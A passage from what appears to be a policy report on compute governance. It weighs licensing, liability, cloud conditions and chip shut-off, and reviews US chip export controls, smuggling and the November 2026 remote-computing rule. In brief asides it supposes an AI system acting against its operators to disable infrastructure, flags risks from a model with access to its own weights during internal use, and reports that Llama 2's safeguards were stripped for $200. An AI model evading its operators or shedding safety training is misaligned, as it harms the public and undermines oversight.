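A government that forbids some kinds of AI development can require developers to get permission before they train a model, or it can penalise those who break the rule afterwards. Lawyers call the first approach ex ante (before the act) and the second ex post (after it). Many safety laws use both. Drivers, for example, need a licence and can be fined for speeding. Punishment alone is usually cheaper and interferes less with people who do no harm, but it works badly against an irreversible disaster whose damage the offender can't pay for.

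### When does a penalty deter?

The standard answer comes from the economist Gary Becker. Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, assumed that people break a rule when they expect to do better that way than by spending their time and money on something else. An offender who cares only about average results will therefore obey when:

penalty × chance of punishment > gain from the offence

If a forbidden training run is worth $1 billion to a developer and the chance of punishment is 25%, the penalty must exceed $4 billion to deter the developer. The earlier calculation of the fine needed for honest reporting follows the same reasoning.

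Governments that regulate AI can't save much on detection by raising fines, because a developer can't lose more money than it has. Becker showed that a government could otherwise save money by catching very few offenders and fining them enormously, since catching offenders takes investigators and courts, whereas a fine only transfers money. A 1% chance of a $100 billion fine costs an offender as much on average as a 25% chance of a $4 billion one. But a developer with only $10 billion can't lose more than that, so a 1% chance of punishment would deter it only from offences worth less than $100 million.

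Detection may also deter more than the formula suggests. People with experience of the courts often say that a higher chance of conviction deters offenders more than a harsher sentence does. In Becker's model, this is true of offenders who like risk. A developer gambling on being first to a very valuable technology might fit that description, although the evidence Becker cites concerns crimes such as robbery and car theft.

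### Should developers pay for harm or follow safety rules?

Fines punish a company for breaking a rule. Liability makes it compensate the people it harms, and the prospect of paying is supposed to make it careful beforehand. Shavell (1984), in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, compared liability with safety rules and found that the choice between them depends on four things: who knows more about the risk, whether the injurer could pay for the harm, whether the injurer might escape being sued, and what each system costs to run.

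Liability usually has an advantage over regulation because the government needs to know less. As Shavell explains in *Liability for Accidents* (2005), a regulator who requires a precaution has to know what it costs and how well it works. Under strict liability, where injurers pay for the harm they cause however careful they were, a court only has to measure the harm. An AI developer normally knows more than officials do about its model and the cost of testing it. But before a training run, the developer may not know what the model will be able to do either. On some subjects, such as biological weapons, a government may have classified information that the developer lacks.

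Safety rules have an advantage over punishment afterwards when a developer could not pay for the harm it causes. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer has assets of $10 billion and its next training run has a 1% chance of leading to $500 billion of harm. Extra testing and security would cost $500 million and cut that chance to 0.1%. This would reduce the expected harm by $4.5 billion, but it would reduce the developer's expected payments by only about $90 million, because the developer cannot pay more than it has. Liability alone would therefore not give it enough financial reason to spend the $500 million, but a safety rule could require it to.

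| | Society | Developer |
|---|---|---|
| Most it can lose | $500 billion | $10 billion |
| Average loss avoided by the precaution | $4.5 billion | $90 million |
| Cost of the precaution | $500 million | $500 million |
| Worth it? | Yes | No |

The precaution's benefit to society is nine times what it costs, but a developer that considers only its own finances will skip it. Liability alone would make the precaution worthwhile for that developer only if it had at least about $56 billion in assets. Some real developers would pay for it anyway, because they care about their reputations and their staff don't want to cause a disaster, but a rule requiring the precaution wouldn't depend on their goodwill.

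Liability deters developers even less when they might escape a lawsuit. If someone used a model to write malicious software, victims might never learn which model it was. They might also struggle to prove that the developer's training choices caused the harm, and by then the developer could be bankrupt. If the developer in the example expects to escape half of such cases, the precaution saves it only $45 million.

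Administrative cost is the most evenly balanced of the four factors. Courts deal with liability only after somebody has suffered harm, while a regulator has to check every developer, including the careful ones. That would be a strong argument against licensing every small AI project, but it is much weaker for the largest training runs, because BIS expected its proposed reporting rule to cover at most fifteen companies.

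Shavell discusses several ways to make liability work when injurers can't pay. One is to hold a second company liable too. A cloud company with $200 billion of assets would save $1.8 billion on average from the precaution in the example, so it would have good reason to insist that a developer take the precaution before renting it chips. But it would also need to check that the developer had complied, and cloud companies can't normally inspect a customer's code. Another option is a minimum-assets rule, which would keep out developers that couldn't pay for the harm they might cause but would leave frontier AI to the richest companies.

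Another remedy is a tax equal to the expected harm. The developer couldn't pay $500 billion after a disaster, but it could pay $5 billion before the run, or $500 million if it took the precaution. The tax would make the precaution worthwhile. But to set it, officials would have to know whether the chance of disaster was 1% or 0.1%, and nobody has a reliable way to measure that.

Officials may know too little to set good safety rules, and liability is a weaker deterrent when those who cause harm can't pay for all of it, so using only one approach leaves its weakness uncorrected. *A Model of the Optimal Use of Liability and Safety Regulation* (Shavell, 1984) found that neither is always better and that using both is generally best. For AI, governments could require a few precautions for the largest training runs and hold developers liable for harm the rules didn't anticipate.

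### Which preventive tools are ready?

The preventive tools range from ordinary paperwork to chips that nobody has built. The table gives their grades in Ansari's hardware paper.

| Tool | What it is meant to do | Readiness according to Ansari |
|---|---|---|
| Licences and approval before training | Let officials examine a developer or a planned run and refuse permission | Currently deployable for reporting; requires R&D if chips enforce the licence |
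| Conditions on cloud access | Make large amounts of rented compute depend on safety measures | Currently deployable |
| Limits on networking between chips | Stop an owner from combining chips into a very large cluster | Near-term for limits outside the chip; speculative inside it |
| Remotely renewed chip licences | Slow or stop a chip when its authorisation ends | Requires R&D; speculative politically |
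| Approval by several parties | Prevent a large run from starting until the required parties agree | Speculative |

A licence could cover a developer in general, like a banking licence, or a single training run above a compute threshold. Ansari bases licensing's top grade on the EU's AI Act and the revoked US Executive Order 14110. Both set reporting and safety duties for large training runs, but neither required developers to get permission first. A legislature could add that requirement without new technology, but it would need officials able to judge applications.

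A legal duty to get approval also doesn't physically stop anyone. A developer with its own cluster could start without permission, and the government would then have to find out and punish it. Licensing therefore prevents violations only by developers that obey the law or fear the penalty, so it still depends on Becker's condition.

Conditions on cloud access are harder to ignore because another company controls the machines. A cloud company could cap a customer's total compute, or ask for the results of an independent audit before a large deployment. Sastry and colleagues would have regulators make the decisions and cloud companies carry them out, since cloud companies earn money from every customer and so have a reason to approve too many. The grade is high because cloud companies already suspend accounts. However, this tool doesn't cover developers that own their chips.

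Networking limits would apply to those developers too. In one proposal that Ansari describes, links outside the approved group of chips would carry less than one gigabyte a second, compared with 900 for Nvidia's own link between H100s. Ansari found no quantitative study of which limit would prevent frontier training without slowing legitimate scientific computing.

A remotely renewed licence would work more like a subscription. A small processor on the chip would hold a digital certificate that the regulator renewed periodically, perhaps with the chipmaker administering the process. In one version, the chip would drop to 1% of its normal performance when the certificate expired, so a 29-day training run would take about eight years. Intel already sells something similar, Intel On Demand, which unlocks features of a processor the customer already owns.

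The security circuits needn't take up much of a chip. In a design by Petrie, thousands of small security blocks each control a piece of the chip's essential logic and need regular authorisation to keep it working. Ten thousand blocks of up to 40,000 transistors each would use about half a percent of the transistors on an H100.

Time is a bigger obstacle than space. Ansari cites an estimate by Aarne and colleagues that such mechanisms would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become widespread. A programme that began in December 2026 would therefore finish between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. Until then, many chips in use would lack them.

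A large computing run could require approval from several parties, such as regulators, independent auditors or an international body, each holding a cryptographic key. Sastry and colleagues compare this to the locks on nuclear weapons that only open with more than one authorised person. Nobody has built a prototype for AI, and designers would still have to decide what happens when one of the parties doesn't respond.

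They would also have to decide how many signatures to require. Imagine five parties who judge independently, each approving 90% of harmless runs and, by mistake, 20% of dangerous ones:

| Rule | Harmless runs approved | Dangerous runs approved |
|---|---|---|
| All five must sign | 59% | 0.03% |
| Any three must sign | 99% | 6% |

Requiring unanimous approval blocks almost every dangerous run, but also four in ten harmless ones. A majority rule blocks far less ordinary research but allows about one dangerous run in seventeen. In practice the parties would probably share information and make some of the same mistakes, so both rules would work less well than the table shows. To judge a planned run, the parties also need details that developers may regard as trade secrets.

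### What can a government do afterwards?

Enforcement after the fact usually begins with a demand for information. Under the AI Act, the European Commission can require the provider of a general-purpose model to hand over documents and answer questions, and can get access to the model to evaluate it. It can then ask the provider to comply with its duties, reduce a serious risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The Commission's AI Office first used these powers in August 2026, when it sent the requests for information described earlier.

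A provider that breaks its duties, gives misleading answers or ignores one of these requests can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The maximum is €600 million for a company with €20 billion in turnover, but only €15 million for a start-up with €100 million in turnover, even if it has raised enough from investors to train a frontier model. The maximum therefore depends on how much a company sells, which may have little to do with how much harm its model could do.

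American state penalties are far smaller. California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation of SB 53 by a large developer, such as making a false statement or not following its published safety framework. New York's RAISE Act will allow up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. At the $3 per chip-hour assumed earlier, $1 million pays for a cluster of 100,000 H100s for three hours and twenty minutes.

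Such penalties may be enough to make a company publish a safety report, especially since one accused of hiding it would also suffer bad publicity. But they couldn't deter a forbidden training run worth hundreds of millions of dollars. They weren't meant to, since neither state's law forbids training above a certain size. A legislature that wanted to forbid some training runs would need to set a much higher maximum penalty.

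Prosecution adds the threat of prison, as US export law already does for chip smugglers. Shavell points out that prison may deter people who have too little money for a fine to deter them. The same could apply to an executive whose company would pay any fine. Because prison costs the public money while fines raise it, prison makes more sense for deliberate offences than for disputes over how many operations a training run used.

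A government can also take away an offender's access to compute. Cutting a developer off from 100,000 rented H100s for 90 days would take away computing time worth about $650 million, and the developer might lose much more by falling behind its competitors. Unlike a fine, this makes a second offence harder, but it also halts the developer's lawful work on the same chips.

### Can officials act in time?

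A cluster of 100,000 H100s can finish a training run of 10²⁶ operations in about 29 days. If a regulator heard about a forbidden run on day 10, gave the developer 14 days to answer questions and took a week to decide, it would reach its decision on day 31, when the developer would already have the model.

Real investigations can take much longer. The Commerce Department investigated Megaspeed for at least 22 months before restricting its access to American goods. The Senate's whistleblower bill would give BIS 60 days, about the length of two of these training runs, just to open an investigation.

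A power to order a temporary pause would help. Developers save copies of a model during training, so they can usually resume from the latest copy and lose little work. At $3 per chip-hour, a pause costs about $7 million a day on a cluster of this size, which is expensive, but the developer could easily be compensated if the suspicion proves wrong. If the developer rents its machines, the cloud company could carry out the order within hours. The AI Act's list of measures doesn't expressly include stopping a training run, and its power to restrict, withdraw or recall a model is more useful once the model is on the market.

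Withdrawing a model works well while the developer keeps it on its own servers, because the developer can turn off access. It works badly once other people have the weights. A model with a trillion parameters stored as 16-bit numbers takes up two terabytes, which a connection of ten gigabits a second can transfer in less than half an hour. A government can then fine the developer for publishing the weights or failing to protect them, but it cannot recover the copies by ordering the developer to withdraw the model.

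Thieves may also care little about penalties. Sastry and colleagues note that criminal groups and foreign states are hard to monitor and have less to fear from the law than a company does. Regulators cannot count on safety training to protect the public after a model is released, either. In one experiment their paper cites, researchers with one GPU and $200 removed the safeguards from Meta's Llama 2 Chat, whose weights were public. The altered model answered most of the harmful requests it was given.

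Rules that apply only at release also miss the danger from internal use. A company may use a new model for months before releasing it, perhaps giving it access to private code and even the model's own weights. If the model could cause serious damage during that time, officials who first examined it at release would be too late to prevent it.

Prevention matters less when harm builds up slowly or can be repaired. If a model gives unfair answers to loan applicants, a regulator can order changes, fine the developer and make it compensate the applicants. Some of the harm would continue during a six-month investigation, but it could still be repaired afterwards.

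### What prevention costs

The main argument against prevention is that it stops harmless work. Officials have to judge a training run before anyone knows what the model can do, and most applicants will have done nothing wrong. Suppose two of 100 large runs a year are dangerous. If reviewers block 90% of the dangerous runs and 5% of the harmless ones, they will stop an average of 1.8 dangerous runs and 4.9 harmless ones a year, so nearly three-quarters of their refusals will be mistakes.

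If each wrongly blocked run costs society $500 million, the mistakes cost $2.45 billion a year. Blocking the dangerous runs is worth that cost if they would do more than about $1.4 billion of harm each on average. This justifies blocking runs like the one in the liability example, whose 1% chance of $500 billion of harm amounts to an expected $5 billion, but not runs whose worst likely result is a few hundred million dollars of fraud.

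Delay could cost more than refusal. If each of the 100 runs left a cluster of 100,000 chips idle for 30 days, the delays would cost $21.6 billion a year. Developers could avoid most of this by applying while they were still building the cluster or preparing the data. The law could also let a run begin if officials had not objected by a deadline. Under American merger law, companies similarly notify the government of a large merger and normally wait 30 days before completing it.

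Remote shut-off has a more serious drawback. Sastry and colleagues warn that hackers, or even an AI system acting against its operators' wishes, could use it to disable computing infrastructure. If someone used a stolen signing key to turn off a million chips, the lost computing time alone would be worth $72 million a day. The damage could be far greater if hospitals or power companies depended on those chips.

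The people authorized to disable chips remotely could also abuse that power. A government could switch off a critic's computers or threaten another country's economy. Ansari considers this the main objection to remote disablement, since many states won't accept such dependence on a foreign authority. Requiring several countries to agree before anyone could disable a chip would reduce the danger, but nobody has designed such an arrangement in detail.

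Even without a remote switch, an approval system gives officials power over which companies may compete. Established developers could lobby for requirements that only they can afford. Sastry and colleagues recommend legal limits on what regulators may demand, public consultation, protection for whistleblowers, internal inspectors and a right to challenge decisions in court. These safeguards are easier to apply to a licensing office than to a chip that has already shut down, because the office has to give reasons and can reverse its decisions.

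### Which risks justify prevention?

Sastry and colleagues propose that governments use compute-based controls only for risks that justify acting before harm occurs. Their main example is harm too large for anyone to compensate for afterwards, which they say is often true of catastrophic risks and risks to national security. For other harms, they note that policymakers have often preferred taxes, fines and penalties.

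The guardrail fits well with Shavell's analysis, because liability fails most clearly when the harm exceeds the injurer's assets. Under it, governments would not use compute controls for copyright disputes, misleading chatbots or most consumer fraud. "National security" is a looser test, which a government could stretch to cover economic rivalry. The argument from compensation supports a narrower test, which is whether a disaster would cost more than the developer and its insurers could pay, or cause deaths that no payment could compensate for.

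Officials would still have to identify such runs in advance, and training compute is an imperfect guide. They could review runs above a compute threshold and refuse only those where they find evidence of a catastrophic risk. Approval rules, conditions on cloud access and temporary pause orders could work this way on existing hardware, though they would need large penalties for developers that went ahead anyway. The case for remote shut-off is much weaker, because it would not be available for years and a government would have to believe that shut-off could prevent worse disasters than it could cause.

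## Which functions have real compute policies served since 2022?

US chip export controls have mainly served allocation. Since October 2022, the US government has tried to leave Chinese companies with less advanced compute than their American competitors, and most of its rules set who may have which chips. Later revisions added more visibility and enforcement because buyers kept finding legal ways around the earlier rules.

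### The first rules and the chips designed around them

BIS issued the first rule on 7 October 2022. It required a licence to send China any chip with both a processing score equivalent to a TPP of at least 4,800 and links to other chips of at least 600 gigabytes a second. Officials would normally refuse the licence.

Only chips that met both tests needed a licence, so Nvidia slowed the links between its chips. It cut the A100's link speed from 600 to 400 gigabytes a second and sold the modified chip in China as the A800. It turned the H100 into the H800 in the same way, without reducing its arithmetic speed for AI. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s, according to its technical report of December 2024. The 2022 rule was meant to allocate compute away from China, but it changed which Nvidia chips Chinese companies bought more than how much computing they could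 do. The rule also gave BIS no information about A800 sales, since nobody had to apply for a licence.

In October 2023 BIS dropped the link test and adopted performance density, as Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* (2023) explains. Performance density is TPP divided by the area of the chip in square millimetres. For the H100:

15,832 ÷ 814 ≈ 19.4

A chip now needed a licence if its TPP was at least 4,800, or if its TPP was at least 1,600 and its density at least 5.92. That ended sales of the H800. Nvidia responded with the H20, which has a TPP of 2,368 and a density of about 2.9. At that density, exporters had to notify BIS only if a chip's TPP was at least 2,400, so the H20 fell just below the threshold. TPP also doesn't measure memory, and the H20's memory was faster than the H100's, which made it useful for inference.

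The 2023 rules extended licensing to 43 countries to stop resale through third parties. They also covered companies headquartered in China, wherever they were located. BIS now named visibility as an aim, requiring exporters to notify it about some high-end gaming chips "to increase visibility into shipments". In the same announcement it asked for comments on the risks of rented computing, so officials knew about the rental problem three years before they wrote a rule on it.

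Two further rules applied higher up the supply chain. In December 2024 BIS restricted high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory that AI chips depend on, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Summary of BIS’s December 5, 2024, Chip Controls*. This was also allocation, since it aimed to limit China's ability to make its own AI chips. A month later, BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) set out checks for fabricators and packagers. These were mainly a fix to enforcement, because investigators had recently found TSMC-made silicon inside an AI processor from Huawei, a Chinese company on the Entity List.

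### A rationing system that never started

The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 was a much more ambitious attempt at allocation. It would have required a licence for advanced chips sent anywhere in the world, with exceptions that depended on the country and the buyer. Hughes Hubbard & Reed's *Navigating New US AI Controls* (2025) calls it a "global rationing system". Close allies would have had almost unrestricted access and arms-embargoed countries none. Dozens of countries in between, including India, Israel, Poland and the United Arab Emirates, would each have had a cap of 790 million TPP until the end of 2027. In H100s, that is:

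790,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 49,900

A country could have put all the chips allowed under its cap in one cluster and finished a training run of 10²⁶ operations in about two months. A company could have avoided the cap by becoming an approved data-centre operator, which would have given it access to more than six times as many chips as the national cap allowed.

An operator with worldwide approval had to keep at least 75% of its controlled chips in the United States and certain allied countries, according to Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025). The operator also had to give BIS 60 days' notice before moving chips between countries under its approval or building in a new one. The approval therefore served both allocation and visibility, because it limited where chips could go and BIS would have learned of some data centres before their owners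 built them.

The rule's small-order exception would have weakened both functions. Each buyer could have received up to 26.9 million TPP a year (about 1,700 H100s) without a licence, and these orders didn't count towards the national cap. Thirty buyers could have imported 51,000 H100s in a year, slightly more than their country's whole cap. If one company secretly controlled all thirty, officials would have needed good ownership records to notice.

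In ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION*, a discussion recorded that month, Dylan Patel of the research company SemiAnalysis said that ByteDance, TikTok's Chinese parent, was a top customer of several American cloud companies. He also said Malaysia had been adding around three gigawatts of data-centre capacity in a few years, about as much as Meta had worldwide at the start of 2024. He thought much of it was for ByteDance and other Chinese companies. These are an industry analyst's estimates, but they explain why officials wanted such a broad rule, with limits on countries that were neither allies nor adversaries.

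Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply. Shortly before then, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule, so the caps were never used to allocate chips. Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* (2025) describes the guidance that BIS published instead. BIS warned suppliers to treat cloud companies that trained models for Chinese customers as a possible sign of military use. The guidance gave suppliers a reason to ask questions but set no general limit on how much computing a Chinese company could rent.

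The ban on sales to Chinese companies abroad stayed in force. BIS later confirmed that chips for a company with a Chinese headquarters or parent still needed a licence in every country outside the United States, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026). These companies could apparently still rent chips for the next eighteen months, and National Law Review (2026) describes data centres appearing in neighbouring countries to meet the demand.

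BIS also tried to make blacklisting harder to avoid. In September 2025 it extended the Entity List's restrictions to companies at least half owned by listed ones, which would have covered subsidiaries under new names. Six weeks later it suspended the change until 9 November 2026, according to the Federal Register (2025). The suspension was part of a trade truce with China.

### Sales to China reopen

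American policy on direct sales to China changed direction twice in 2025. In April the government told Nvidia it needed a licence to sell the H20 chip there, and Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge on chips and purchase commitments. In August the government agreed to grant licences in return for 15% of the revenue. Chinese officials discouraged companies from buying the chip.

On 8 December President Trump said he would allow sales of the H200 to China, with the government taking 25%. The H200 has the same TPP as the H100, nearly seven times the H20's. In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security put this into a regulation that replaced the presumption of refusal for chips of this class with case-by-case review. The regulation capped total exports of a product to China at half of its sales to American customers. If Nvidia sold 400,000 H200s in the United States, China could have up to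 200,000, four times what the Diffusion Rule would have allowed Poland.

The regulation also collects information. Exporters must show that Chinese orders won't delay American ones, have an American laboratory test each shipment, and give BIS a list of intended remote users, according to Policy Risk's *Nvidia Chips Get Green Light for China with Strings Attached*. But these conditions produce information only if sales take place. In late February 2026 Nvidia told investors that the US government had approved small numbers of H200s for China, that it had earned no revenue from them, and that it didn't know whether China would let them in. By then, the policy had redistributed almost no compute, at least through Nvidia's legal sales.

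### How the November 2026 rule works

The interim rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 applies export controls to rented computing. According to BIS (2026), the rule is meant to stop companies from getting around existing restrictions "through remote computing arrangements". BIS published the rule, but the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote it.

A supplier of advanced chips must first establish whether the data centre serves companies that are headquartered, or have a parent, in China, Macau or another arms-embargoed country. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) lists the countries, which include Russia, Iran and North Korea. The supplier must also look beyond the data centre's direct customers, because the rule can apply when an unrestricted company rents the chips to train models for a Chinese company, or merely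 provides it with models.

The supplier then needs a licence if those companies can use more than 12 million TPP in total, or about 758 H100s. These chips and their supporting equipment would draw around a megawatt, a tenth of the size at which BIS told exporters in its May 2025 guidance to look more closely at a data centre. The 12 million TPP limit is also less than half of the Diffusion Rule's small-order exception, but that exception counted chips delivered in a year, while the new limit counts compute that restricted companies can access.

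An operator can't avoid the trigger just by spreading the chips over several sites, because linked data centres count together, even if the link is only digital. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) points out that the rule doesn't clearly settle whether to combine chips rented by unrelated customers at one site. For example, if two unrelated Chinese companies each rent 500 H100s at the same site, each has 7.9 million TPP and together they have 15.8 million.

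A supplier needs a licence only if it has "knowledge" of the restricted use, which in export law includes awareness that the use is highly probable. That standard would normally reward suppliers for not asking, but here they must obtain information about the data centre's customer checks, including who directly or indirectly owns or controls its customers. If the data centre can't or won't answer, the law presumes that the supplier knew of a prohibited use unless the supplier resolves the doubt before the sale. The presumption applies even though a refusal doesn't prove that a Chinese company is renting the chips.

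These duties continue after delivery. A data centre that later provides restricted companies with more than 12 million TPP needs a licence even if the chips do not move, because BIS treats the change of use as a transfer within the country. When a supplier delivers chips without a licence, it must tell the recipient about this duty, as Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) explains.

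Operators that already provided "significant" computing power to restricted companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. Any operator without one by then may "face future export restrictions", even if it applied in good time and BIS has not yet decided. Computing used only for commercial recommender systems, such as the software that picks videos for a social media feed, can qualify for an exemption if the exporter reports it.

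The rule separately requires a licence for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whoever will use them. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) also lists the United Arab Emirates as newly covered, but the Bureau of Industry and Security names only the five in its summary of the rule. Buyers with an American headquarters or parent are exempt if the supplier reports the shipments monthly. According to National Law Review, each report must name the parties, their parents and the destination, and give the product, TPP, quantity and date. This is much more informative than a billing address, but the required details don't include the serial numbers that inspectors need.

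The rule also tightens the checks on who designs the chips that foreign factories make. It formally repeals most of the Diffusion Rule, including the national caps, the programme for approved data centres and the control on AI model weights.

### Three functions in one order

Suppose a Singaporean cloud company orders 3,000 H100s for a site in Malaysia and plans to rent 1,000 of them to a Chinese developer. The supplier needs a licence because the chips are going to Malaysia. The supplier's questions about the site's customers should also reveal the developer, whose rented chips total 15.8 million TPP, which is over the trigger. Up to this point, the rule provides visibility. BIS can then use it for allocation by refusing the licence, or by approving the sale on condition that the Chinese developer gets less compute.

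If the cloud company starts without Chinese customers and signs the developer a year later, it needs its own licence. Renting out the chips without one would be a violation BIS could punish, so the same limit now serves enforcement. BIS would still learn of the change only if somebody reported it or an investigator found it. The monthly reports wouldn't help, because they cover sales to American companies.

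BIS also claims that much of this was already illegal. It says the 2023 rule covered any data centre where a restricted company was the buyer or used more than half of the computing power. On that reading, renting 600 of a site's 1,000 H100s to a Chinese company would have been illegal, even though 600 H100s come to only 9.5 million TPP. BIS wants companies in that position to report themselves. They may well object, because BIS advised in 2009 and 2014 that providing computing capacity was outside its rules, according to Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). Morrison Foerster calls the agency's claims about past deployments "contestable". Lawyers also doubt parts of its authority to regulate remote access.

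The rule leaves at least two ways for a Chinese developer to get a lot of compute. It covers data centres outside the United States, so by its terms it doesn't stop the developer from renting chips inside the country. And 758 chips can do serious work. DeepSeek reported that the final training run of V3 took 2.788 million chip-hours on H800s, or about 57 days on its 2,048 chips. On 758 H100s, the same run would take:

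2,788,000 ÷ 758 ≈ 3,680 hours, or about five months

That excludes the experiments run beforehand, and developers have since built much larger models. The trigger would slow a developer working at that scale but wouldn't stop one that could wait.

### How many chips did smugglers move?

Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, published one of the most careful studies of AI chip smuggling in June 2025. They estimated that smugglers probably brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips into China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. The range is wide because they had to rely partly on press reports about particular smuggling networks.

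A cluster of 10,000 H100s, the low end of the range, would need almost ten months for a training run of 10²⁶ operations, while one of 140,000, the high end, would need three weeks. The smuggled chips are a mix of models spread among many holders, so neither figure describes an actual cluster. If the median is about right, smugglers brought in nearly three times as many chips in one year as the Diffusion Rule would have allowed India over three years.

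Later reports suggest that large-scale smuggling continued. In July 2025 the *Financial Times* reported, based on sales contracts and company filings, that at least $1 billion of restricted Nvidia chips had reached China in the three months after the US government restricted the H20. The newspaper counted only sales it could trace, so the total was probably higher.

### Prosecutions, penalties and staff

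On 8 December 2025 the Justice Department announced Operation Gatekeeper, a case about a network that had exported or tried to export at least $160 million of H100s and H200s. A Texas company, Hao Global, and its owner had pleaded guilty. On the same day, President Trump announced his plan to sell H200s to China. The two decisions are legally consistent because the defendants had no licence, but the government will find it harder to persuade a jury or an ally that a chip is dangerous when it plans to take a quarter of the price of those sold to China.

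At an assumed $30,000 a chip, $160 million would buy about 5,300 chips, less than 4% of the median estimate for 2024. A larger case followed in March 2026, when prosecutors charged three people linked to the American server maker Super Micro, including a co-founder, but not the company itself. Prosecutors allege that the defendants sold about $2.5 billion of servers to a company in Southeast Asia, that many went on to China, and that the group set up dummy servers to deceive inspectors. If the allegations are true, a physical inspection can fail even in the right building unless the inspector checks that the machines work and match their serial numbers.

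The largest civil fine BIS can normally impose is about $375,000 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is higher. If a smuggler buys $30 million of chips and resells them for $45 million, the gain is $15 million and the maximum fine is $60 million. By Becker's condition, the fine deters a risk-neutral smuggler only if the chance of paying it is above 25%. Seizure of the goods and up to 20 years in prison add to the deterrent, but the smuggler may be a shell company with no money and a director outside American reach.

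BIS has few staff to raise that chance. In the 2024 financial year, it had fewer than 600 employees and a budget of about $191 million to run controls on everything from chemicals to aircraft parts. Grunewald and Fist noted that a single export control officer covered Southeast Asia. Malaysia alone has 55 data-centre projects running, so an officer who inspected one a week would need more than a year to visit them all. The November rule adds licence applications from four Southeast Asian countries to this workload. Moving the customer checks to suppliers saves officials some work, but BIS staff still have to read what suppliers send.

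Foreign governments can also help. Soon after BIS blacklisted Megaspeed and six other companies, Malaysia advised its data centres not to host them, lease them space or provide them services, as CNA's *Malaysia advises data centres to cut links with US blacklisted firms* (2026) reports. American officials can encourage such help through the November rule, under which countries that tolerate evasion risk import restrictions and a lower status under export controls.

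### Did China end up with less compute?

Nvidia's legal sales in China fell. In October 2025 Jensen Huang said that the company's share of China's market for advanced AI chips had gone from 95% to zero. American controls explain much of the decline, but Chinese regulators had also told large technology companies to stop buying some of the chips Nvidia could still sell them.

In Epoch's 2025 data set, the United States had about 75% of AI supercomputer performance and China had 15%. We would expect such a gap if the export controls worked, but American companies were also spending far more on data centres. The data set also misses most of the world's capacity, and it may understate China's share because Chinese owners have good reasons not to disclose smuggled chips.

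Two pieces of evidence suggest that the shortage is real. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that money had never been his company's problem, but the ban on advanced chips was. In June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, told Congress that Huawei, China's leading AI chip designer, could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year. Kessler was defending the controls, and also warned that China was catching up fast. But if his figure was right, the median estimate of the number of chips smuggled in a year was about 70% of Huawei's annual output. In that case, better enforcement could matter as much as another change to the licensing rules.

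None of this measures the effect of export controls on models. DeepSeek trained V3 on chips that Nvidia had designed to comply with the 2022 limits, so its success is better evidence that those limits were weak than that export controls can't work. A test of the controls would compare Chinese developers' compute with what they would have bought without the rules, which nobody can observe.

### The argument over the controls

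Supporters argue that compute is one of the few inputs to AI that the United States can withhold, and that even a temporary lead is worth having if AI becomes important in war or cyber attacks. John Moolenaar, the Republican who chairs the House committee on China, welcomed the November rule because it closed "dangerous export control loopholes" (Select Committee on the CCP, *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting*, 2026). His argument for consistency is hard to dismiss, since a ban on sales does little if the same company can rent the same chip abroad.

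Critics say that the controls give Chinese companies a guaranteed market for domestic chips and cost American firms revenue that pays for research. Jensen Huang called the policy "a failure" in May 2025 for roughly these reasons, though Nvidia has a commercial interest in the question. China's government says the November rule goes against a consensus between the two countries' leaders, according to *Commerce Curbs Chips Access After Nvidia CEO Resigns* (Moroses, 2026). The controls also burden companies in Malaysia or Brazil that have no Chinese customers but will now have to wait for licences.

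Much of the disagreement depends on what limits Chinese chip production. If Huawei could make many more chips whenever it had the orders, selling H200s to China would take customers from it and slow its progress. If Huawei already sells every chip it can make and lacks the machines to expand, imported H200s add to China's total supply. Kessler's estimate supports the second view for 2025, as long as the separate controls on chipmaking equipment hold, but that support weakens as China equips more factories.

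The frequent rule changes cause problems whichever side is right. In under two years, a Malaysian data centre has faced a proposed national cap, then no cap, then a licence requirement for every shipment to a buyer without American ties. WilmerHale describes the latest rule as part of a sequence of "disparate efforts". Companies build data centres to last many years, and buyers who expect the rules to change may stockpile chips beforehand or look for suppliers outside American control.

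### Twelve policies compared

The table lists the export controls alongside reporting laws and public compute programmes. "Function delivered" means what each policy had done in practice by early December 2026, where there is evidence.

| Date | Policy | Intended function | Function delivered | Present status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | US: first controls on AI chips for China | Allocation | Weak allocation; Nvidia sold slightly modified chips | In force, much amended |
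| October 2023 | US: performance density test and wider licensing | Allocation, with some visibility and enforcement | Stronger allocation of chips, but not of rented compute | In force, amended |
| October 2023 | US: reports under Executive Order 14110 | Visibility | Some visibility for officials, from an unpublished pilot survey | Revoked January 2025 |
| January 2024 | US: NAIRR | Allocation | Allocation to more than 800 projects, some of which might have happened anyway | Running |
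| March 2024 | India: subsidised chips through IndiaAI | Allocation | Partial allocation; about six in ten chips idle in February 2026 | Running |
| January 2025 | US: AI Diffusion Rule | Allocation and visibility | None from the caps, which BIS never enforced | Repealed November 2026 |
| July 2025 | Malaysia: permits for American AI chips leaving the country | Visibility and enforcement | Little visibility; the trade minister doesn't know who imports the chips | In force; disclosure law planned |
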